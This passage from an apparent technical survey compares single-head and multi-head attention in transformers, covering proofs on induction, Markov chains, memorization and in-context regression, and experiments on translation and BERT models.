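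Adler also trained a complete transformer layer on 6,144 tokens with fixed vectors from GPT-2, a 2019 language model. The layer had to recall which token belonged with the query, find the input pair containing that token, and return the pair's other member. Both members of a pair shared one position, so again there was only one place to attend to. With a budget of 512, the best multi-head models were nearly perfect. From a budget of 256 upward, some single-head runs scored close to zero and the rest stalled at about 81%. These low scores must partly reflect a failure of training, because a larger head can represent everything a smaller one can, and no single-head run scored close to zero at smaller budgets.

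### Why the two results do not conflict

Nearest-neighbor search applies one rule to all vectors, including ones the model has never seen, so the model has almost nothing to store. But every comparison uses all d directions, and if these are divided among heads, no head can make the full comparison. A list of relations, by contrast, may follow no rule, so the model has to store each entry. Because each query involves only one entry, different heads can store different parts of the list.

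The margins also differ. In Adler's construction, a correct pair scores at least three times as high as any wrong one. Random points in 64 dimensions have dot products with the query that are typically about 0.125 from zero. The gaps between them are therefore small, and losing a few directions can easily change which is largest.

Language may well involve both kinds of task, but neither paper shows how often each occurs. The proof by Amsel and colleagues relies on data distributed the same way in every direction, and they note that text is discrete and may behave differently. Adler's GPT-2 test uses real token vectors but an artificial list of relations.

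### Memorizing examples

Memorization falls between these cases, because what counts is mainly the number of heads multiplied by their size. Mahdavi, Liao and Thrampoulidis (2023), in *Memorization Capacity of Multi-Head Attention in Transformers*, consider one attention layer with a linear readout. Each example consists of n context tokens, a query and an arbitrary label. They prove that h heads of size s can memorize at least

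$$h\,(\min(n, s) - 1) + 1$$

examples if n is less than the model width. The proof also assumes that the tokens of each context are linearly independent, and that any n of the queries are as well.

For each example, the heads' weighted averages of the tokens form one long vector. If these vectors are linearly independent across examples, a linear readout can assign them any labels. In the proof, each new head makes the vectors of another min(n, s) − 1 examples linearly independent of the earlier ones. Where necessary, large scores put nearly all of the new head's softmax weight on a single token, so that it doesn't interfere with the examples that earlier heads handle.

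For a width of 512 and contexts of 256 tokens, the usual split gives these guarantees:

| Heads | Head size | Examples guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 256 |
| 2 | 256 | 511 |
| 8 | 64 | 505 |
| 32 | 16 | 481 |
| 512 | 1 | 1 |

The formula's guarantee for one full-width head is only about half that for two heads, because head size beyond the context length does not raise it. The guarantee changes little between two and 32 heads, which Amsel and colleagues take as support for the usual convention. It is only a minimum, so one wide head might still handle a 257th example, but Mahdavi and colleagues also found no benefit from heads larger than the context length in experiments on synthetic data.

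## Replacing heads with depth or gates

A multi-head layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so a model could instead compute those heads one at a time in successive layers, provided that each head still sees the original input. This is a general way to trade heads for depth, but on some tasks extra layers do far more than replace one head each.

### One layer per head

To replace a layer with h heads, double the model width. The first half of each position's vector holds the original input, and the second half starts at zero. Each of the h heads then gets a layer of its own:

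1. The head in layer c uses the query, key and value matrices of the original head c, padded with zeros so that it reads only the first half.
2. Its output matrix writes to the second half, where the residual connection adds the result to those of earlier heads.
3. The feed-forward networks in all layers but the last output zero, which leaves the stream unchanged.
4. The last feed-forward network adds the second half to the first and resets the second half to zero.

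Suppose the input is (4, 1, 0) and two heads contribute (3, 0, 6) and (0, 5, 5):

| Step | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (4, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| After the first head | (4, 1, 0) | (3, 0, 6) |
| After the second head | (4, 1, 0) | (3, 5, 11) |
| After the last feed-forward network | (7, 6, 11) | (0, 0, 0) |

The last step is linear, but a feed-forward network applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of exact constructions that includes this kind of simulation for self-attention, uses the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z to compute the linear step with ReLUs. With enough hidden units, the same network can also carry out the original layer's feed-forward step.

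Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder–Decoder Transformers*, prove the corresponding theorem for cross-attention, in which the queries come from one sequence and the keys and values from another. A translation model uses cross-attention to draw on the source sentence while generating the translation. Their construction gives each head a separate slot for its output and combines the slots at the end. The proof requires the model width to be at least the combined length of the slots, but the slots must also be empty. If they overlapped with the original vector, the first head's output would change later heads' queries. Padding the vectors with zeros, which the proof allows, prevents this overlap.

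With heads of the usual size d/h, both versions need a width of 2d, and the attention parameters double from 4d² to 8d². The slowdown is a bigger problem, because hardware can run the heads of one layer in parallel but has to run stacked layers one after another, even though no head here uses another's result. GPT-3, with 96 layers of 96 heads, would become a model with 9,216 layers. Researchers have trained very deep BERT models with one head per layer, but not on this scale.

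*Two Heads Are Better than One* (2025) gets the same count in a different setting, where an outside algorithm repeatedly calls a small one-layer, single-head transformer and stores the results. The number of calls is proportional to heads times layers if the small model can read the whole input. If the model can read only a quarter of the input at once, the algorithm needs about 16 times as many calls.

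The simulation relies on residual connections and spare width but omits layer normalization. Normalization rescales each vector as a whole, so the growing total in the second half would distort the input preserved in the first. Ahvonen and colleagues show how to prevent this by storing every number together with its negative, which keeps the mean at zero, and using extra coordinates to keep the vector's length constant. This doubles the width again.

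### Induction in one layer and in two

Induction is the standard example of a task in which a later head builds on the result of an earlier one. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* derives its lower bound for one layer by using the layer to send messages. A sender has k bits and a receiver wants one of them, but the sender does not know which. The bits and the receiver's choice determine a sequence in which each bit follows a marker, "?" for the wanted bit and 0 for the others, with another "?" at the end. If the bits are 1, 0, 1 and the receiver wants the second, the sequence is "0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?". Induction at the last position returns the token after the earlier "?", which is the wanted bit.

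The head's output there is a weighted average, to which the sender's bits and the receiver's markers contribute separately. For each head, the sender can condense all the bits into one average vector and one total weight, and the receiver can finish the calculation. If the layer solves the task, this message lets the receiver recover any of the k bits, so it must be at least k bits long. Its length is proportional to heads × width × precision, so that product must grow with the sequence. The proof allows any function after attention, so this requirement holds even with an unlimited feed-forward network.

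The difficulty is that the vector at a bit's position does not yet contain the marker before it. In a two-layer model, the first head can copy each token into spare coordinates of the next position's vector. The second head then attends to positions where the stored token matches the current one, and copies the token found there. In the string "baebcabebdea", an example from *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024), the last letter is a. The most recent position that stores an a holds the letter b, so the model predicts b.

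This takes one head per layer, a fixed width and a number of bits that grows logarithmically with sequence length. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two single-head layers are enough even without feed-forward networks. The first layer needs only position information, and the second just has to compare content.

### Markov chains of order k

In a Markov chain of order k, the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the last k symbols. A model given a sequence from an unknown chain can estimate these probabilities by finding earlier occurrences of the last k symbols and counting what came next. For example, with k = 2, the sequence ABCBABAAB ends in AB. Earlier in the sequence, AB is followed once by C and once by A, so the estimate is one half for each. For k = 1, this is induction averaged over all matches.

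A two-layer transformer with k heads in the first layer can solve the task by directly extending induction. At each position, head j copies the symbol j positions earlier into its own slot. The second-layer head then counts how many of the k stored symbols match the last k symbols of the sequence, and a large multiplier puts nearly all its attention on positions where all k match.

Earlier experiments had suggested that two-layer models need about k heads to learn Markov chains of order k. Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (*Transformers on Markov Data*, 2024) trained single-head models for longer and found that two layers learned chains of order up to 4, and three layers learned chains of order 8, the highest they tried. To explain this, they looked for constructions with fewer heads.

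The first uses depth alone, with one head per layer, and each layer can double the stretch of text that each position covers. The first layer combines each symbol with its predecessor, the second combines pairs that are two positions apart, and so on. The theorem gives the number of layers as log₂(k + 1), rounded up, but that count seems to leave out the final layer that looks for matches. For k = 1, the formula would allow a single layer of fixed width, which contradicts the lower bound for induction.

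Without feed-forward networks and normalization, a model cannot do much better, at least if the attention patterns before the last layer depend only on position. With H heads, a position can combine its own information with that of H others, so a layer extends its reach by a factor of at most H + 1. Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues prove that the last of L layers cannot match k symbols if

$$(H_1 + 1)(H_2 + 1)\cdots(H_{L-1} + 1) \le k - 2$$

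where $H_1$ to $H_{L-1}$ are the head counts of the earlier layers. For k = 10, the product must be at least 9. That takes at least eight heads in one layer, two heads in each of two layers, or one head in each of four. Heads in the same layer add to the reach, while layers multiply it.

### Packing the context into one head

The three-layer construction avoids this limit by storing k symbols in a single average. The first head gives them weights proportional to 1, 3, 9 and so on (powers of 2 in the original version), with the largest weight on the oldest. Because the weights differ so much, both the symbols and their order can be recovered from the average. The second layer encodes the k symbols before the current one in the same way. The third layer compares the code for the end of the sequence with the stored codes of earlier contexts.

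For k = 2, the weights are 1/4 and 3/4. With one coordinate each for A, B and C, the final context AB has the code (0.75, 0.25, 0). The table compares it with the context before each position in ABCBABAAB:

| Position | Symbol there | Two symbols before | Code | Dot product | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | C | AB | (0.75, 0.25, 0) | 0.625 | 1.000 |
| 4 | B | BC | (0, 0.75, 0.25) | 0.188 | 0.300 |
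| 5 | A | CB | (0, 0.25, 0.75) | 0.063 | 0.100 |
| 6 | B | BA | (0.25, 0.75, 0) | 0.375 | 0.600 |
| 7 | A | AB | (0.75, 0.25, 0) | 0.625 | 1.000 |
| 8 | A | BA | (0.25, 0.75, 0) | 0.375 | 0.600 |
| 9 | B | AA | (1, 0, 0) | 0.750 | 0.949 |

The plain dot product would select position 9, where the context is wrong, because its code is longer. Layer normalization can rescale all codes to length 1, so that the true matches score highest. If the model then multiplies the scores by 200, each true match gets more than 28,000 times the weight of position 9.

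The gaps shrink quickly as k grows. For k = 8, the newest symbol has a weight of only 1/3,280. The rescaled codes for AAAAAAAB and AAAAAAAA have a dot product that differs from 1 by about 0.00000005, so the model would need a multiplier of around 200 million to tell them apart reliably. This construction therefore needs more bits per parameter as k grows. The models that learned chains of order 8 may have found codes with wider gaps, or failed to distinguish some similar contexts without much increase in loss.

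### A feed-forward network in place of a head

The first two layers of this construction do not depend on each other, so *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) combines them into one layer with two heads, followed by a layer with one head. This reverses the simulation at the start of the section.

The paper then removes one of the two heads. The remaining head computes $v_n$, the code for the k symbols before position n. The model also needs $u_n$, the code for the k symbols that end at position n. The two contexts share all but one symbol, so a feed-forward network can compute $u_n$ by removing the oldest symbol from $v_n$ and adding the current one:

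$$u_n = 3v_n - \frac{3^k}{U}\, e_{\text{oldest}} + \frac{1}{U}\, e_{\text{current}}, \qquad U = 1 + 3 + \dots + 3^{k-1}$$

Here e is the vector with a 1 in the coordinate of the given symbol and 0 elsewhere. The current symbol is still in the residual stream. The oldest symbol has more than two thirds of the total weight in $v_n$, so its coordinate is the only one above one half. Subtracting one half from every coordinate and applying ReLU leaves only that coordinate nonzero, and layer normalization scales it to 1. At position 9 in the example, $v_9$ is (1, 0, 0), the oldest symbol is A and the current one is B. The formula gives (3, 0, 0) − (2.25, 0, 0) + (0, 0.25, 0) = (0.75, 0.25, 0), as required.

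The table lists the constructions, with the model width for k = 8 and three symbols.

| Layers | Heads | Feed-forward networks and normalization | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | k, then 1 | No | 39 |
| About log₂(k + 1), plus one | 1 per layer | No | At most 67 |
| 3 | 1 per layer | Yes | 21 |
| 2 | 2, then 1 | Yes | 21 |
| 2 | 1 per layer | Yes | 21 |

One layer is still not enough for long sequences. For k = 3, Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues prove that a layer with H heads, width d and p bits of precision can handle a sequence of T symbols only if p(2H + d) + 2 ≥ T/3. With 16 bits of precision and GPT-3's head count and width, the bound rules out a single layer only for sequences longer than about 600,000 symbols, so it matters mainly for narrow models.

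Some evidence suggests that training finds the two-layer solution. *What One Cannot, Two Can* reports that in a single-head model trained on chains of order 3, first-layer attention covered the three preceding positions, with the most weight on the oldest. The paper's proof about gradient descent applies only to chains of order 1, and it assumes that the feed-forward network already works and that only the position scores and one multiplier are trained.

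### Does depth times head count have to reach a threshold?

The Markov constructions can encode many symbols in one average because the symbols come from a small alphabet and always sit at the same distances. Retrieving several real-valued features from unpredictable positions is harder. For such D-retrieval tasks, Yu and colleagues conjecture that a model with L layers of h heads can be efficient only if L × h is at least D. D heads in total are enough if the model has sufficient spare width, because it can use the simulation above to spread the D heads of their one-layer solution over several layers.

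They tested it with two-layer models on their synthetic task with D = 4. The table compares these models with the one-layer models of about the same width on sequences of 128 tokens.

| Layers | Heads per layer | Layers × heads | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.0303 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.0102 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.000428 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.000477 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.0000038 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.00000057 |

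With two layers, the error fell by a factor of about 110 from one head to two, and further heads brought no clear improvement. The drop occurred where the conjecture predicts. But two layers with one head each did far better than one layer with two heads, and about as well as one layer with three, so the product of layers and heads does not determine the error.

Another rule would fit the break equally well. If layers multiplied a model's reach as they do in the Markov bound, the condition might be that (h + 1)<sup>L</sup> is at least D + 1. For D = 4, this also requires four heads in one layer or two heads in each of two layers. Testing a model with three single-head layers would distinguish the rules, because its 3 heads are fewer than the 4 required by the earlier rule, but 2³ = 8 exceeds the 5 required by this one. Yu and colleagues do not report such a test, and they describe a rigorous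 theory for several layers as an open problem.

### A gate in place of several heads

*MEGA* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) uses a single head and multiplies its output, coordinate by coordinate, by a vector called a gate. The paper proves that one gated head is as expressive as several ordinary heads if the function that computes the gate is a universal approximator of the whole input sequence.

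The proof sets the gate to b/a wherever the single head outputs a and the multi-head layer would output b. Suppose two tokens have the values (10, 2) and (4, 6). A single head that weights them equally outputs (7, 4). Two heads, one for each coordinate, could take the first coordinate from the first token and the second coordinate from the second token, which gives (10, 6). The gate must then be (10/7, 6/4), or about (1.43, 1.5).

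The gate function has to compute the multi-head output to find these numbers, so the theorem effectively assumes that the gate can do the whole computation. The same proof would work if a constant vector of ones replaced the attention head, since the gate could then equal the multi-head output. The theorem therefore gives no evidence that single-head attention helps compute that output.

It also fails when the single head outputs zero. If two tokens have the values 5 and −5 and the head weights them equally, the output is 0, and no gate can turn that into 5. Near such inputs the required gate grows without limit, so universal approximation theorems do not cover it.

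The gate in the model is much weaker than the one in the theorem. Ma and colleagues compute it with one linear map followed by SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU whose output never falls below about −0.28. If the single head outputs 2 where several heads would output −2, the gate would have to be −1, which is outside its range. The gate's input at each position is a moving average of the sequence that gives less weight to more distant tokens. This average provides some context, but a linear map followed by SiLU cannot approximate arbitrary functions even of the average.

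## What training finds with one head and with several

A model may be able to represent a function without learning it. Gradient descent, which starts from random weights and changes them step by step to reduce the error, can settle on a poor solution. One-head models fell short of their theoretical limit on cyclic graphs for this reason, and some deep single-head models diverge during training. Even with a perfect optimizer, training uses a finite number of examples, and a model that is more flexible than the task requires can fit the noise in them.

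In-context linear regression is a useful test case because one attention layer can perform it and the errors can be worked out mathematically. The prompt contains n input-output pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, followed by a new input $x_q$ whose output the model must predict. Within a prompt, every output is $y_i = \beta \cdot x_i$, sometimes with added noise. The coefficients β change from prompt to prompt, so the model cannot memorize them and must predict from the pairs. Each pair forms one token, and the token for the new input has a zero where the output would be.

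### The best one head can do

Cui, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Superiority of Multi-Head Attention in In-Context Linear Regression*, derive the lowest error of one softmax head when the inputs are standard normal vectors with p coordinates and the outputs have no noise. The best head gives example i the score $x_i \cdot x_q / v$, and the model multiplies the weighted average of the outputs by v:

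$$\hat{y} = v \sum_i \alpha_i y_i, \qquad \alpha_i \propto e^{x_i \cdot x_q / v}$$

This works because weighting a standard normal distribution by $e^{a \cdot x}$ moves its mean from 0 to a. With many examples, the weighted average of the inputs is therefore close to $x_q/v$, and that of the outputs is close to $\beta \cdot x_q / v$. Multiplying by v gives the right answer. With a large but finite number of examples, the expected squared error is approximately

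$$\frac{v^2 - 1}{n} \left(1 - \frac{2}{v^2}\right)^{-(p+2)/2}$$

If v is small, the scores are large, so a few examples receive most of the weight. If v is large, the weights are nearly equal, and the model multiplies the chance fluctuations in the average output by a large number. For p = 5, the error is lowest at v ≈ 2.85, where it is about 19.2/n.

Cui and colleagues then let a second head subtract from the first and prove that the best setting of this pair has a lower error than one head. In one case their formula covers, the second head's scores are all zero, so it computes the plain average of the outputs. Subtracting that average lowers the minimum error for p = 5 to about 11.8/n. Simulations with five coordinates and 1,000 examples closely matched the formulas, and two heads again had a lower error than one. But the researchers set the weights here by formula, so the results do not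 show what training would find.

The comparison also assumes each head is wide enough to compare all p coordinates. Cui and colleagues widen the tokens with a linear layer before attention and recommend a total width much larger than the number of heads. With narrower heads, the low-rank bottleneck could cancel the benefit of using several heads.

### Why two heads help

Softmax weights are never negative, but linear regression needs negative weights. If an example's input points in the opposite direction from $x_q$, a high output for that example suggests a low output for $x_q$. Two heads can produce negative weights if their scores have opposite signs and the model subtracts one head's output from the other's. Suppose the first head gives two tokens scores of 0.1 and −0.1:

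| Token | Score in first head | Weight in first head | Weight in second head | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.550 | 0.450 | 0.100 |
| B | −0.1 | 0.450 | 0.550 | −0.100 |

Each head gives both tokens a weight of about one half, plus or minus a small correction. The subtraction removes the half and leaves a difference almost equal to the score.

For n tokens with small scores $s_i$, the approximation $e^s \approx 1 + s$ gives the first head's weights as $(1 + s_i - \bar{s})/n$, where $\bar{s}$ is the average score. The second head's weights are $(1 - s_i + \bar{s})/n$, so the difference is $2(s_i - \bar{s})/n$. If the scores are $\gamma\, x_i \cdot x_q$ and the model multiplies the two outputs by μ and −μ, the prediction is

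$$\hat{y} \approx \frac{2\mu\gamma}{n} \sum_i y_i\, (x_i - \bar{x}) \cdot x_q$$

This is almost the prediction after one step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. If the estimate of β starts at zero, a step with learning rate η changes it to $(\eta/n)\sum_i y_i x_i$. The two heads do the same with η = 2μγ, except that they first subtract the average input $\bar{x}$. The model's weights do not change during this calculation.

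The approximation improves as γ shrinks, as long as μ grows to keep 2μγ fixed. In the limit, the error in the noiseless setting is about (p + 1)/n, or 6/n for p = 5, which is less than a third of the best error with one head. One head cannot use the same strategy, because with tiny scores its output is almost entirely the constant part that a second head would remove.

Without a softmax, attention weights can be negative, and a single head can carry out the gradient step. The task therefore needs a second head only because softmax weights cannot be negative.

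### Positive and negative heads in trained models

Trained models do form such pairs. In *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, He, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained one-layer models from random weights on prompts with 40 examples, five input coordinates and a noise variance of 0.1. In every model, each head came to depend on essentially two numbers, one multiplying $x_i \cdot x_q$ in the score and the other multiplying the head's average of the outputs.

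| Heads in the model | Score factors | Output factors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 0.13 and −0.13 | 3.50 and −3.50 |
| 4 | 0.13 for one head, −0.13 for two, about 0 for one | About 3.5 for the positive head, −3.5 in total for the two negative heads, about 0 for the last |

For the two-head model, 2μγ is about 0.887, close to the theoretical optimum of 0.879 for these settings. The four-head model computes nearly the same prediction, with two heads sharing the negative role and one doing nothing. The two-head and four-head models have the same error, which is lower than the one-head model's.

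An approximate formula from the paper shows the size of the advantage. With noise variance $\sigma^2$, the lowest expected squared error is

$$1 + \sigma^2 - \frac{1}{1 + C\,(1 + \sigma^2)\,p/n}$$

where C is e ≈ 2.72 for one head and 1 for two or more. In these experiments, that gives about 0.37 and 0.22, and 0.1 of each is noise that no model can predict. By this formula, one head needs about 2.7 times as many examples in the prompt to reach the same error. The formulas for noiseless data agree reasonably well, since their ratio is 3.2 for p = 5 and approaches e as p grows.

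He and colleagues also explain why training finds this arrangement. The constant part of the softmax adds a term to the error proportional to the square of the sum of all output factors. Gradient descent reduces this term by moving the sum towards zero. Several heads can do this with output factors of opposite signs, whereas a single head would have to output nothing. Another term pushes the two factors within each head towards the same sign, so a head with a negative output factor also develops negative scores.

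Later in training, the score factors shrink while the output factors keep growing, which brings the model closer to the gradient step. The same pairs appeared when the researchers replaced the exponential in the softmax with other functions that are roughly linear near zero. This supports the explanation, because the cancellation depends only on that near-linearity and on the normalization.

When a prompt contains two regression tasks, four heads can form a pair for each task, with one positive and one negative head. In one experiment with three heads, a single head served as the positive head for one task and the negative head for the other, and the model could still make a separate gradient-step prediction for each task.

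### Learning to combine several tokens

In regression, two heads are enough however many examples the prompt contains. In *When Do Transformers Outperform Feedforward and Recurrent Networks?*, Mousavi-Hosseini, Sanford and colleagues (2025) study a task that needs more heads as the number of relevant tokens grows. Each position in a sequence of N tokens comes with a list of q other positions, and the output at that position is a function of the tokens at the listed positions. The lists change from one sequence to the next.

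A one-layer transformer with q heads can fetch q tokens, one per head, and combine them with a feed-forward network. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues prove that the number of training sequences this model needs grows only logarithmically with N. The theorem applies to the best-fitting model under a limit on weight size, so it does not guarantee that gradient descent will find that model.

With too few heads, no amount of training data is enough. The proof uses an output that adds up the squared lengths of the q relevant tokens, after centering and rescaling. If each token has p coordinates, the mean squared error of a model with h heads is at least

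$$1 - \frac{h\,(q + p)}{qp}$$

however large the feed-forward network is. For q = 10 and p = 100, five heads leave an error of at least 0.45, and the bound rules out a perfect fit with up to nine heads. For q = 10 and p = 10, it rules one out only with up to four. The paper's summary says that exactly q heads are necessary, but the proof of that for tokens of any length places extra restrictions on the QK circuit.

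The example also depends on attention coming before any nonlinear step. A head passes on a weighted average of the token vectors, and the squared lengths of the individual tokens cannot be calculated from the squared length of that average. If an earlier feed-forward network computed each squared length, one head could average them. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues note that one head is enough when the output is a plain average of the relevant tokens. Several heads are therefore most useful when the model must combine tokens before it can compute anything from them.

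### How heads become different

Heads in the same layer start nearly interchangeable, and two identical heads would receive identical updates throughout training. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) explains how the small random differences between heads grow. In the paper's task, one token in a sequence contains a signal and the others contain only noise. The model must output the token with the signal, and it averages the outputs of all its heads.

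In one version, the signal has a fixed part and a part whose sign flips at random between sequences. All heads first learn the fixed part. They stay nearly identical until the differences between them have grown enough for some heads to follow the positive version of the flipping part and others the negative. Because these differences start out tiny and random, their growth takes time proportional to the logarithm of the token length D. Learning the fixed part takes more than order D training sequences, and specialization takes more than order D log D. In a simulation with two heads and D = 10,000, specialization began about ten times later than the learning of the fixed part.

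If the signal varies in several directions, the heads learn those directions one at a time, from most variation to least. Heads that look redundant partway through training may therefore take on different roles later.

Some redundancy does lasting harm in this task. A signal with a fixed part causes few problems, because all heads can stay partly aligned with it whichever sign the flipping part has. But if the whole signal can reverse direction, heads aligned with one direction do not match the signal when it points the other way. Their softmax weights must still sum to one, so they add noise to the output. A learned output factor for each head does not solve this, because a fixed factor cannot switch a head off for one sequence and on for the next. Sagitova and colleagues prove that for such signals, the error of standard softmax attention stays above a positive limit however strong the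 signal is.

One proposal is to normalize all heads together, so that a head with low scores contributes little. This version can reach the lowest possible error with one head for each form the signal can take. In a test with handwritten digits, standard softmax heads each learned a mixture of digits, while jointly normalized heads learned distinct ones and had a lower error. In the regression task, extra heads are harmless because a head that is useless for one prompt is useless for every prompt, so training can set its output to zero.

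Heads can also specialize in different steps of a procedure. In *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) train one-layer models to find paths in a tree. For example, a tree might have the root R and the edges R–A, R–B and A–C. Each edge is a token with one slot for the parent and one for the child. To go from C to the root, one head attends to the token with C in the child slot and copies it, which gives the parent A. Repeating the step with A gives R.

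Going from the root to C is harder, because R has two children and only one of them leads to C. The model therefore writes the path from C to R first and then reverses it. In the paper's solution, one head finds the next node while a second tracks the stage and triggers the reversal at the root. Yang and colleagues prove that gradient descent finds the one-head solution for the first task and the two-head solution for the second, and that both work on new trees. So training can produce a useful division of labor between heads, although the two-head solution does not prove that one head would fail at the second task.

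### When extra heads raise the error

More heads can make predictions worse when data are limited. *Patch Attention Wisely* (Chen, Chen and Wang, 2026) studies models that forecast a time series from its recent history, cut into patches of equal length. In the paper's simplified model, attention has no softmax, and its weights depend only on a patch's position. Each head learns one pattern of weights within a patch and one multiplier for each patch. The forecast's coefficients can be arranged in a matrix with one row per patch. Each head contributes a matrix of rank 1, so h heads can produce any matrix of rank up to h.

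With h heads and N patches of length P, such a table has h(N + P − h) free parameters, as long as h is smaller than both N and P. For 12 patches of length 12, that is 23 parameters with one head, 44 with two, 63 with three and 80 with four. The model has to estimate all of them from the training data, even if the best forecast needs only 23.

Chen and colleagues tested this on simulated data for which a table of rank 1 is almost optimal. They measured excess risk, which is how much the expected squared error exceeds that of the best linear forecast from the same history. They tested all 36 combinations of six history lengths and six forecast horizons, with 100 training series and 20 repetitions for each.

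| Heads | Settings with higher mean excess risk than one head | Settings where the 95% interval for the change was entirely above zero |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34 of 36 | 28 of 36 |
| 3 | 35 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| 4 | 36 of 36 | 30 of 36 |

The interval was never entirely below zero, so no setting showed a clear benefit from extra heads, even though the researchers used validation data to choose the patch length and when to stop training.

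The result reversed when the best forecast required rank 3. In one such setting, the excess risk was 0.134 with one head, 0.068 with two, 0.010 with three and 0.011 with four. Across the 24 rank-3 settings in the main comparison, a fourth head never lowered the mean risk and clearly raised it in 20. A third head usually lowered the risk, but clearly raised it in one of the 12 settings where the third component of the forecast was small.

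The amount of data probably explains much of the contrast with in-context regression, where extra heads did no harm. He and colleagues used a fresh batch of 256 prompts in each of 500,000 training steps, or 128 million prompts, so their models had little chance to overfit. The forecasting result also depends on each new head adding parameters. If the heads shared a fixed width, as in most transformers, adding heads would leave the parameter count unchanged, so the count would give no reason to expect more overfitting.

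## Single-head models trained on real tasks

The simplest test on real data is to give every layer one full-width head and retrain the model. Vaswani and colleagues did this in 2017 with a model that translated English into German, using six encoder layers to process the English sentence and six decoder layers to generate the German one. They divided a width of 512 among 1 to 32 heads and changed nothing else. In the table, BLEU measures how closely the translations match human ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

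| Heads per layer | Head size | Perplexity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 5.29 | 24.9 |
| 4 | 128 | 5.00 | 25.5 |
| 8 | 64 | 4.92 | 25.8 |
| 16 | 32 | 4.91 | 25.8 |
| 32 | 16 | 5.01 | 25.4 |

The model with one head scored 0.9 BLEU below the best setting, a larger drop than the 0.5 from removing two of the six layers from both the encoder and the decoder. Models with very narrow heads also did worse, and a separate test suggests that their small queries and keys are the reason. With eight heads, shrinking only the queries and keys from 64 dimensions to 32 lowered BLEU to 25.4, and shrinking them to 16 lowered it to 25.1. At both of these sizes, the models with more heads scored higher, although they also had 5 to 7 million more parameters.

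The paper gives one figure per setting, so small differences may be noise, and the training settings were those of the eight-head model. But a later experiment found the same pattern in a language model. In *SAS*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models of width 768, with 1 to 96 heads, on scientific papers. Perplexity was 6.08 with one head, fell to a low of 5.82 with 12, and then rose again. The difference between one head and 12 is about 0.04 in loss, compared with about 0.07 between one head and eight in the translation model.

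Most of the extra heads may not need to learn their attention patterns. *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation* (2020) compared encoder layers with eight learned heads, one learned head, and one learned head plus seven with patterns fixed in advance. In models with six encoder and six decoder layers, one learned head did consistently slightly worse than eight. Adding the seven fixed heads made the model almost indistinguishable from the one with eight learned heads.

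The gap is much larger when a layer with fewer heads is also smaller. Yu and colleagues kept head size fixed, so using fewer heads made the layer smaller. On the shortest CIFAR-10 inputs, they measured a validation accuracy of 50.5% with one head and 69.7% with eight.

### Very deep models with one head per layer

In *Multi-head or Single-head?*, Liu, Liu and Han (2021) replaced each layer of h heads with h single-head layers and divided the feed-forward network among them. In the translation model, a layer with eight heads of size 64 and 2,048 hidden units became eight layers, each with one head of size 64 and 256 hidden units. This kept the total number of heads the same and the number of parameters almost the same.

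Here each head reads a residual stream that earlier heads and feed-forward networks have changed. Liu and colleagues wanted this because it lets later heads build on the results of earlier ones. In the exact simulation from the section on depth, by contrast, spare width preserves the original input for every head.

| Original model | Single-head version | Parameters | Test | Original | Single-head |
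|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation model, 6 + 6 layers, 8 heads | 48 + 48 layers | 63.2M and 63.6M | English–German, BLEU | 27.90 | 28.40 |
| BERT base, 12 layers, 12 heads | 144 layers | 109.5M and 110.0M | MNLI, accuracy | 84.4 | 85.6 |
| | | | SQuAD 2.0, F1 | 80.4 | 82.4 |
| BERT large, 24 layers, 16 heads | 384 layers | 335.1M and 337.4M | MNLI, accuracy | 86.3 | 87.7 |
| | | | SQuAD 2.0, F1 | 84.3 | 85.7 |

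In MNLI, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. SQuAD 2.0 is a version of the SQuAD question-answering dataset that includes questions without an answer. On GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, the deep single-head models did better than the original models on seven and scored about one point higher on average. The original models did better on two of the three tasks that compare the meanings of sentences.

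The deep models were harder to train. With standard initialization, neither the 48 + 48-layer model nor the 384-layer model converged properly. The 144-layer model did, but it failed when the researchers changed the variance of its initial weights or used other common initialization schemes. Admin, a method that adapts the initialization to the model, made all three trainable without changes to other settings. Admin does not seem to explain the higher scores, since the 144-layer model did about equally well with and without it.

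Liu and colleagues found that, once trained, the two versions of BERT base ran at roughly the same speed on an RTX 3060, a consumer graphics card, despite the deep version's extra sequential steps. The original was slightly faster for small batches and short sequences, and the deep version was slightly faster for large batches. This is probably because large batches keep the card busy with either version, while small ones leave it partly idle during each of the deep version's 144 steps.

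The translation model trained about two times slower with 48 + 48 layers than with 6 + 6. The paper is inconsistent on whether the deeper models need fewer passes through the data. According to its introduction, a single-head model with 36 layers converged faster than a six-layer model, but according to a later section, the six-layer model converged faster than the one with 48.

### One head or more depth

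Liu and colleagues conclude that the main advantage of several heads is stable training, since a model with several heads per layer needs fewer layers. But their comparison changes both the number of heads and the depth, the latter by a factor of 8 to 16. It also changes the feed-forward part, because the 48-layer encoder applies 48 small nonlinear steps in sequence instead of the original's six large ones.

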